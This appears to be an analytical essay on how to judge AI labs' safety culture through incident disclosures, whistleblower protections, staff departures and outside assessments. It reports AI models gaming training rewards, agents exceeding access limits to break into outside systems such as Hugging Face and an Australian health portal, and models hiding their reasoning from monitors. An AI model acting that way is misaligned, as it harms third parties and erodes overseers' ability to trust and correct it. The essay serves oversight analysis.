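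Anthropic slowed its own training and product work before the summer's incidents became public. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. Around the same time it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

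These decisions are stronger evidence than a pause after a scandal, because no public incident forced them. They still deserve some caution, because Anthropic chose which sacrifices to publicise and described these together on 31 August, when it had a reputation to repair. It also had commercial reasons to act, since faulty training tasks can produce a worse model and weak security can let someone steal it. The company deserves credit for admitting that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about training environments as false alarms.

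### What OpenAI's report gave away

OpenAI's embarrassing decision to publish the advice of 27 June counts in its favour, because a careless lab would have preferred to describe only the technical flaws. But OpenAI was also under legal pressure, which made it risky to leave out a decision that investigators might later find. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the Alabama attorney general sent the company a subpoena in the week of publication, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

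The company also published two versions of its main admission on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter account that they "should" have and that weak escalation had contributed to the incident. OpenAI accepted only in the shorter account that it had fallen short of a standard. News coverage quoted the milder version, so a reader who relied on that coverage would have underestimated OpenAI's candour. However, Forlini noted that the report omits the exact instructions that researchers gave the agents and contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's account.

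### How long labs take to tell the people affected

Disclosure delay is a useful measure because labs often publish the dates. The time a lab takes to discover an incident depends mainly on its monitoring, so it is best measured separately from the time the lab then takes to inform those affected, which depends much more on choice.

| Incident | Happened | Lab found it | Lab told those affected | Became public |
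|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January 2026 | August | No date given | September |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents with the break-in, but this is weak evidence of openness because OpenAI had little choice. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI.

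The Australian case is a better test because the victim did not know about the breach. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 30 to report it, and the agency that runs the portal took five more days to inform Australia's national cyber agency. OpenAI reported the breach by emailing a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws.

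Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. He also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records and that it had spent the delay checking the facts (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

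The need to check facts reasonably explains some of the delay, especially as OpenAI was examining many possible incidents at once. The Hugging Face breach was also far more serious, so it was bound to get attention sooner. But OpenAI did not need to complete an investigation before first warning a victim. It could have told the Australian government that an agent had probably entered the government's system and that details would follow. The 30 days are therefore better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than the full 84 days that made headlines.

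Anthropic was quicker to inform victims, though not to detect incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, because an outside partner's test environment had an internet connection that neither company knew about. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Nobody had forced Anthropic to disclose the incidents, which makes its disclosure more informative than OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face. Anthropic calls its review "proactive", but it started only two days after OpenAI's announcement, and incidents from April had gone undetected until the review.

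Anthropic's quick first account of the incidents needed correcting. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures, since the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong. Further analysis suggested that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

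Correcting a flattering explanation is good evidence of candour, because a careless lab would rather leave it in place. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had not already agreed to show the transcripts to outside investigators, who might have found the error anyway.

### OpenAI's account of its practice

OpenAI has explained why it disclosed some incidents faster than others. After outsiders revealed that its agents had written to several websites, which OpenAI called the "wiki incident", the company said it had historically treated misalignment (model behaviour that developers did not intend or authorise) as a research question. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company disclosed such behaviour in research publications but handled the Hugging Face breach as a conventional security incident. In the same statement, OpenAI conceded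 that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosure. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was still notifying other parties whom its models had affected in less significant ways.

This account is plausible. Until 2026, misbehaviour in a test rarely affected anyone outside the lab, so a research paper was a natural place to describe it. But the choice of category had consequences for other people, because staff who regard an event as a research finding will ask whether it is interesting and well understood, rather than whom they need to warn, as they would after a security incident. OpenAI's treatment of the wiki incident as a research finding suggests that its habits had not adapted to what its models could do.

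On 16 September, OpenAI published a disclosure framework and six new cases of AI misbehaviour. An incident no longer has to cause harm or form part of a pattern before the company reports it (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency*, 2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CBS News that this was a step in the right direction but that the process remained internal and voluntary (*OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

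### Why a lab that reports more can look worse

By mid-October, OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported. A reader might conclude that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than those of a lab with no list. But the number of published incidents depends on three things:

published incidents = incidents that happened × share the lab finds × share it publishes

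Suppose one lab has 20 incidents, finds 80% of them and publishes all that it finds. Another has 60, finds 20% and publishes half of those. The first lab publishes 16 incidents and the second publishes 6, although the second had three times as many incidents. Counting published incidents against a lab gives it a reason to stop looking for them.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Since July, OpenAI has extended its monitoring and lowered its threshold for publication, so its list of incidents could grow even if its models behaved better. OpenAI cautions that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

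Even the dates on the list can mislead. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June and came to light months later, whereas OpenAI published one from 6 October within ten days. The shorter delay may mean that detection has improved, but the list could not yet include any October incident that OpenAI will take three months to find, so delays for recent incidents will always look short at first.

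It is more useful to ask who found each incident, how serious it was, and how hard the lab searched for others. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts. Its second covered about 481 million and found no further incidents of similar severity. A lab that wanted to avoid bad news would not have searched so widely. But Anthropic designed the search and judged the results itself, and its first search had shown how easily a scan can miss a case.

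Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) backed a call in September for a coordinated slowdown, but that endorsement shows little about how their own staff handle an alarm. An empty incident list at either company would also show little, because a lab that never searched its old test records would have the same list as one that searched thoroughly and found nothing.

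## What current and former employees reveal

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach does not record whether anyone objected to the advice of 27 June, but someone on duty that day could easily say. Staff hear the arguments behind a decision and see what happens later to the people who lost those arguments. However, they may not be free to talk, and those who do are not typical of the workforce.

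### What staff are free to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that April, refused and was prepared to forfeit about $1.7 million, most of his net worth, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*. After the news site Vox revealed the agreements, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known.

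Anthropic had a milder version of the practice. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

These contracts make the earlier record hard to interpret. If criticism could cost a person $1.7 million, both contented and worried employees would tend to keep quiet after leaving, so the silence of someone who left OpenAI in 2022 is almost no evidence of whether they were worried.

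In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give up agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, to let staff report safety concerns anonymously and to tolerate open criticism. Several people still at OpenAI signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

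The signatories also complained about gaps in whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. The dangers the signatories feared were not yet illegal, so an engineer who thought a lawful release was reckless had no protection for saying so.

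California's SB 53 narrows this gap. Since January 2026 it has barred frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the rules in SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

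Most of a lab's staff fall outside SB 53's definition of a covered employee. A product engineer who notices a skipped test can rely only on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegality. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who takes a concern to a newspaper or an outside research group.

In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online channel for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously and exchange messages with officials afterwards. The EU's rules against retaliation were due to cover these reports from 2 August 2026, but they would probably do little to protect an employee in San Francisco.

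The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, could reach further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, so reports of some lawful but dangerous conduct would qualify. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Another pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier safety laws such as California's with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Its effect on SB 53's protections for staff would depend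 on the final text.

Even under a good law, it is hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. An outsider could not prove that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

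### Four people who left

The best place to begin is the employee's job, because it determines what they could have seen. An outsider can then ask whether the account includes anything that can be checked, what the employee gained or lost by speaking, and whether the company's reply addresses the actual complaint.

**Jan Leike** co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

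Leike was well placed to know what his team asked for and what it received. His complaint can also be checked against OpenAI's public promise to give the team 20% of its computing power, which Fortune later reported the team never got. That report is stronger evidence than his phrase about shiny products, because the promise was a specific number and a careless lab would be much more likely than a careful one to miss it. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, so his general verdict calls for some caution, but the move does not affect the shortfall in computing power. His evidence is now more than two years old and dates from when OpenAI was much smaller.

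**Calvin French-Owen**, an engineer who helped build the coding tool Codex, gave a more mixed account in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). In his roughly one year there, the company grew from about 1,000 people to 3,000. He wrote that good ideas came from the bottom up, teams acted quickly without asking permission, and the company could change direction at once. His own team built and launched Codex in seven weeks, working late nights and weekends. He thought more people worked on safety than outsiders assumed, mostly on practical problems such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons rather than on AI systems seeking power. He also thought OpenAI should publish more of that work.

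The essay is useful because French-Owen had no quarrel to justify and because he reported things that an admirer and a critic would interpret differently, such as a seven-week launch that could show skill or haste. He does not contradict Leike, who left as he arrived and had worked on the long-term risks that French-Owen found less prominent. But an engineer on a product team would seldom have seen a safety researcher try to stop a launch, so his good opinion of his colleagues is little evidence of what happens to a researcher who tries.

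**David Robinson** oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches at OpenAI and helped draft its Preparedness Framework for safety. He resigned and published *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* in The Atlantic in October 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* summarises his argument that OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then strengthens its safeguards, a method the company calls iterative deployment. He argued that this method guarantees periodic failures and that the failures grow with the models' abilities. He wanted labs to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake does not end in disaster.

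Robinson was one of the few people who could compare 12 launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his essay, which says that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". His initial scepticism also makes his account more credible. Talking Points Memo, a political news site whose editor was looking for a reliable narrator, noted that Robinson was not a programmer and had joined in 2023 sceptical of both the hopes and the fears about AI. After three years at OpenAI, he concluded that he could not dismiss the fears. The same commentary raised the possibility that he had simply absorbed the assumptions of his workplace, as Schein would expect of anyone who stays that long.

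OpenAI responded that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had paused training that summer. But a company can pause training after a serious incident and still rush its ordinary launches, so the reply does not refute Robinson's main complaint.

The published extracts mostly cite events that were already public, such as the Hugging Face breach, which weakens Robinson's case. An observer who has already counted the breach should not count it again because he mentions it. He does add his judgement, as someone well placed to make it, that the breach was typical. He would have added more by describing one launch, with its date, a skipped check and the name of the person who approved it. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture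 is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for change, but found that the pace made it nearly impossible.

**Jacob Coxon** resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, both at Anthropic and earlier at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI and gambling with people's lives. In a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, he said he thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but felt obliged to reach self-improving AI first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

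This is rare testimony about an underlying assumption, from someone who had worked in two labs recently enough to compare them. It is weaker evidence about conduct. Coxon told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with rivals, but was worried about where the pressure would lead, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He also told the Wall Street Journal that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Both admissions weaken his case, so he had little reason to invent them.

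Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to go, though he still owned OpenAI shares. Anthropic did not comment immediately, but Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger was still being described as a team leader in November, which is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism of this general kind. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would tolerate criticism of a named manager or a particular release.

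Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Without an example, a reader can't tell whether he meant a serious lapse or the ordinary difficulty of living up to high standards. Comparable first-hand accounts from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are scarcer, perhaps because employees there are content or cautious, or because journalists are less interested.

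### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They responded with a letter to the company's safety leadership, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The recipients included the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety across the company and can halt releases. The researchers published the letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day.

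Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said the company did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. According to the letter, he tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood while the company was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation.

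Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree to preserve monitorability, people's ability to follow a model's reasoning and notice when something is wrong. He said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. According to the letter, he coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

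OpenAI's complaint against Wang, as she described it, concerned an executive's email account. She had received access to help with recruiting, and said she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and her phone showed both inboxes together. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

All three deny leaking details of new model designs that would be harder to monitor to The Information, a technology news site. They argue that the article damaged their work. They also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody put that allegation to them.

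OpenAI's research leaders said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". Their statement, which Financial Express carried in full, said the decisions were not about raising safety concerns, OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and it forgives mistakes made in good faith. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. METR declined to comment.

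Neither side has published the documents that would settle the dispute. OpenAI has not released the policies, the dates of the violations or the findings of its investigation. This is reasonable, since employers generally keep personnel matters private and a detailed account might expose the information OpenAI wanted to protect. The researchers have not published the messages in which managers approved their outside contacts, or Wang's requests to the IT department. They may be unable to, because the records belong to OpenAI.

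The first factual dispute is whether the researchers broke a rule. OpenAI calls its policies clear, whereas the letter describes norms and rules that were still changing. A dated copy of the policy and the messages in question would do much to settle this. The second dispute is about motive, and proof of a violation would not resolve it, because a company can have a valid ground for dismissal and use it only against people it wants to remove. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports Balesni's claim that OpenAI fired the researchers for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation". To test that claim, an investigator would look for employees who had mishandled similar information without annoying anyone, and find out whether they kept their jobs.

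For now the dismissals are weak evidence of retaliation. A lab that punished dissent might well dismiss people who worked closely with outside critics, but they also have more opportunities to break a confidentiality rule, so they face a higher risk of dismissal even at a fair company. SB 53 would offer them limited help because it does not protect disclosures to METR. OpenAI's case is also hard to accept in full, because "a significant breach of trust" is a conclusion and the public has seen none of the facts behind it.

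### Why remaining staff may go quiet either way

The researchers' letter is mainly about their former colleagues, who they say have become afraid to speak. This fear can be real even if OpenAI is right about the violations. Employees act on what they believe could get them dismissed, and OpenAI's staff had seen three experienced colleagues leave at once for reasons the company would not explain in detail. An employee who can't tell which email or conversation broke the rules has to avoid the whole subject, and might cancel a permitted call with an outside assessor or decide not to put a concern in writing.

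Even a small risk of dismissal can deter employees from speaking candidly to METR. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, mostly on salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). A few very large awards may inflate the average. But for an employee with a package of that size, a 2% chance of dismissal is an expected loss of £46,000 from one year's pay, and the employee gains nothing personally from an awkward conversation with METR.

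OpenAI may want some of this caution. If the researchers did mishandle secrets, discouraging others from doing so is legitimate, and leaks can also make managers less willing to share information with safety staff. But unexplained punishment deters useful conversations as well as harmful ones. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The statement of 9 October endorsed such collaboration but contained no rules for it. Publishing such rules would reduce the fear without revealing anything about the three cases.

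The researchers are not neutral witnesses to morale at a company they have left. Better evidence would be a drop in how many questions staff ask outside assessors, or a change in anonymous survey answers between September and November. OpenAI could collect both kinds of data and show them to its directors.

### Who leaves, who stays and who seems to agree

At a company that loses several hundred people a year, only a handful write in a national magazine about why they left. Most take another job and say nothing. Those who publish are likely to be unusually worried, angry or good at writing. Because of this selection effect, their average opinion is a poor estimate of what leavers in general think, let alone of what staff think.

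Employees who stay are a selected group too. Their shares are worth more if the company does well, and public criticism could damage both the share price and their careers. Anthropic's stock market debut in 2026 complicated this incentive. Its staff can now see the effect of bad news on the share price each day, but those who are free to sell also depend less on the company's goodwill. Owning shares doesn't make employees dishonest, but it gives them a reason to praise the company and avoid criticising it, so a critical remark from a current employee under their own name usually deserves more weight than a favourable one.

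Departures also change the mix of opinions in a team. Suppose that 20 members of a team of 50 think the company is moving too fast. Ten of them resign, and managers replace them with ten people who are happy with the pace. The next staff survey shows the worried share falling from 40% to 20%, although nobody has changed their mind and nothing has become safer. A director who sees only the two survey results would draw the wrong conclusion. She would need to know how the people who left had answered, or at least how many had left.

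After Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, at least eight more researchers left by late August, including co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Anyone who asked OpenAI's safety researchers that autumn whether they trusted the company would have missed many of those most likely to say no. Answers from a safety team can also be biased the other way, because labs hire its members partly for their concern about AI. Widespread concern on the team may therefore reflect recruitment more than management.

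### How many departures are unusual

An observer needs to know a team's normal turnover to judge whether a few resignations are the exodus that news reports often describe. A team of 50 with yearly turnover of 15% loses an average of 50 × 0.15 = 7.5 people a year, so seven or eight departures are unremarkable. If people leave independently of one another, the chance of at least three exits is about 99% in a given year and about a third in a given three-month period. Three resignations alone therefore show little, even if all three make the news.

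The normal rate of staff turnover varies between labs. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire on the share of staff hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. If the same proportion left in each of the two years, the yearly losses would be as follows.

| Lab | Still there after two years | Implied yearly turnover | Expected leavers from a team of 50 |
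|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 6 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 9 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 10 |

These figures date from May 2025 and cover all kinds of staff, so they are only a rough guide to a safety team in 2026. They also don't include people's reasons for leaving. Anthropic's high retention could come from a good culture, a rising valuation or both.

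The OpenAI departures of 2024 pass this test. At least 11 people left between April and August, including Kokotajlo, Leike and Sutskever. At OpenAI's usual rate of departures, a group of 50 would lose about four people over five months, and the probability of losing 11 or more by chance would be under 1%. The actual group was probably smaller, which would make the losses more unusual. But the calculation assumes that each person decides independently whether to leave, and people often leave when their manager does. It shows that something unusual happened to the group, but not what caused it.

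Turnover rates don't help explain the dismissals of October 2026. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in the same week after an investigation, so their exits reflect one decision by management rather than each researcher's own judgement of the company.

The reasons employees give for leaving can be more informative than the number who leave. If one in ten departing employees normally mentions safety and six in ten do so this year, the change deserves attention even if total turnover is normal. Labs could learn these reasons from exit interviews, although employees who want a good reference may soften their criticism.

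### What 394 signatures amount to

The share of staff matters for open letters too. The dismissed researchers put the number of OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter to the US government about slowing AI development, at 394. That is too small a share of the company to suggest a revolt.

The share of employees who signed the letter is hard to establish. On 28 July, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories with LinkedIn's employee count for each company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces his results: 546 of 5,567 at Anthropic (9.8%), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google and its DeepMind lab (1.9%). LinkedIn lets people describe their own jobs, so its totals may include contractors and people who have left. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to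 nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* says the Financial Times put OpenAI's workforce at only 4,500 in March, with a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year.

OpenAI's 394 signatories make up 3.8% of its staff by the LinkedIn headcount, 4.9% if the company had already reached 8,000 people, and 8.8% if it still had 4,500. The true share in July was probably between 4.9% and 8.8%, or slightly lower. By any of these estimates, more than nine in ten employees did not sign. By contrast, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return.

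A better denominator would leave out sales, legal and office staff, who had less reason to sign. The share among researchers must have been higher, and Mowshowitz observed that the best-known people signed at well above the average rate. No lab has published the number of researchers needed to calculate their share.

Even the exact share of staff who signed would not measure dissent, because an employee could sign in agreement with the boss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies welcomed the letter. The letter asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, so it also attracted people who opposed slowing down now. This makes differences between labs hard to interpret. Anthropic's 9.8% may mean that its staff worry more, or that they felt freer to sign once Amodei had. Few people at xAI appear to have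 signed, perhaps out of indifference or fear, or because nobody passed the letter round.

The signatures show only that hundreds of people at competing labs were willing to put their names to the statement that AI development might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. The personal comments beside the signatures go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no individual participant was willing to stop, which matches the assumption Coxon later attributed to Anthropic.

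### Unnamed staff in the Axios report

On 24 November 2026, Axios published a report based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees thought the companies should stop training new models, while others believed they could still fix the problems. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says they described unreleased models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* emphasises a division between ordinary researchers and executives over how fast to go.

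Anonymity protects people who could lose their jobs for speaking, and agreement among so many sources makes outright invention unlikely. But readers cannot tell which teams the sources belonged to, whether they saw the tests or heard about them, or how many of the people Axios approached were not worried. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 16,000 employees, according to LinkedIn, so two dozen people can show that a view exists inside a company but not whether 1% or 50% of their colleagues share it.

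The claims about models are easier to check than those about executives, because a test leaves records that an assessor could examine. A fear that leaders will choose profit is a prediction, and it is evidence about culture only if a past choice supports it.

Neither company's published reply disputed the staff's account of the models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own detriment. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. The delay is a more useful answer than the general assurances because an outsider could ask for the original date and why it changed.

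After the article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. At a hearing, members of Congress could fill in some of what the article left out by asking each witness which team they worked in and what they had seen firsthand. Witnesses under oath, like those in the 2026 trial over OpenAI, also face a penalty for lying. But an employee who testified in public would lose the anonymity that made it safe to talk to Axios.

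## What outside assessors learn when they are let in

An outside assessor can promise employees confidentiality, which isn't possible in a public hearing, and can put the same questions to hundreds of them. They may also see records that journalists never see. Regulators and expert panels have used this kind of access to examine culture in aviation, nuclear power and banking, but the outsiders let into AI labs have mostly examined models.

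### The Boeing panel

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and in 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of how the company managed safety. The panel first met in March 2023 and finished in February 2024. Its methods and findings are in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. (The FAA, or Federal Aviation Administration, is the US aviation regulator.)

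Boeing supplied more than 4,000 pages of documents, and one team of panel members analysed over 100 policies and procedures. Another team analysed seven staff surveys that Boeing and two trade unions had run. The panel also conducted more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, over 11 weeks. The interviewees included line workers, executives and one director at Boeing, as well as FAA staff.

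The panel found a "disconnect" on safety culture between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company. Panel member Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer, said in his *Opening Statement* to a Senate committee in April 2024 that employees heard that safety came first, but saw that this was true only while production stayed on schedule. Managers urged them to speak up, but those who did got little feedback, and those who insisted could lose out at the next pay rise. The panel heard this complaint at almost every level and site it visited.

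The whole panel endorsed the finding De Luis described, and its report had no dissenting opinions. This matters because De Luis lost his sister in the second crash, and a reader might expect him to be severe. By September 2024 the FAA had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

Boeing's documents alone would have given a better impression of its safety management. Its written procedures matched the international and American frameworks for managing safety, but many employees did not understand their own part in them. The company counted how many people had finished its safety training but did not measure what they had learned. Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. The managers who decided pay, promotions and discipline might also have to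 investigate safety matters, which gave employees a reason to be careful about what they reported.

Boeing had some influence over the review. It arranged the logistics of the interviews, and every request went through two company contacts. Panel members had to sign non-disclosure agreements, which kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report and prevented them from using assistants. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel did not describe the briefing, so it may have been routine advice or a warning. Either way, a lawyer's briefing is more likely to make employees guarded than critical, so the criticism the panel heard is stronger evidence than praise would have been.

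In January 2024, while the panel was still working, a door plug with missing bolts came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Three months later, De Luis told the Senate that the accident had not really come as a surprise, given what the panel had found. Because he said this after the accident, it is weaker evidence for the panel's methods than a warning published beforehand would have been.

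### How nuclear assessors cross-check their evidence

The NRC has written down how to assess a nuclear plant's culture in much more detail than anyone has for an AI lab. It uses its nine traits, which it did not develop for routine inspections, when failings at a plant prompt a special one. Assessors must examine each trait with at least two methods, and at least two assessors must collect the evidence independently. When interviews and observation agree, and so do the assessors, the finding is less likely to be a product of one method or one person's impression.

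The NRC chooses the interviewees itself, at random from staff lists. It aims to interview about 20% of the workers and supervisors in the groups closest to the failings, 10% in the other main groups, and every head of department. Suppose 8 people in a department of 80 have seen a manager suppress a test result. If the company chose the interviewees, it could leave out all eight. A random 10% sample would include at least one of them about 59% of the time, and a random 20% sample about 85% of the time.

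Assessors who run group interviews check that the participants are the people they selected and question any substitutes. Managers who turn up among ordinary staff have to leave. Assessors also ask for specific examples of what happened, which are harder to rehearse than opinions. The NRC warns against group interviews on sensitive subjects, because a few people can dominate the discussion and others may feel pressure to agree.

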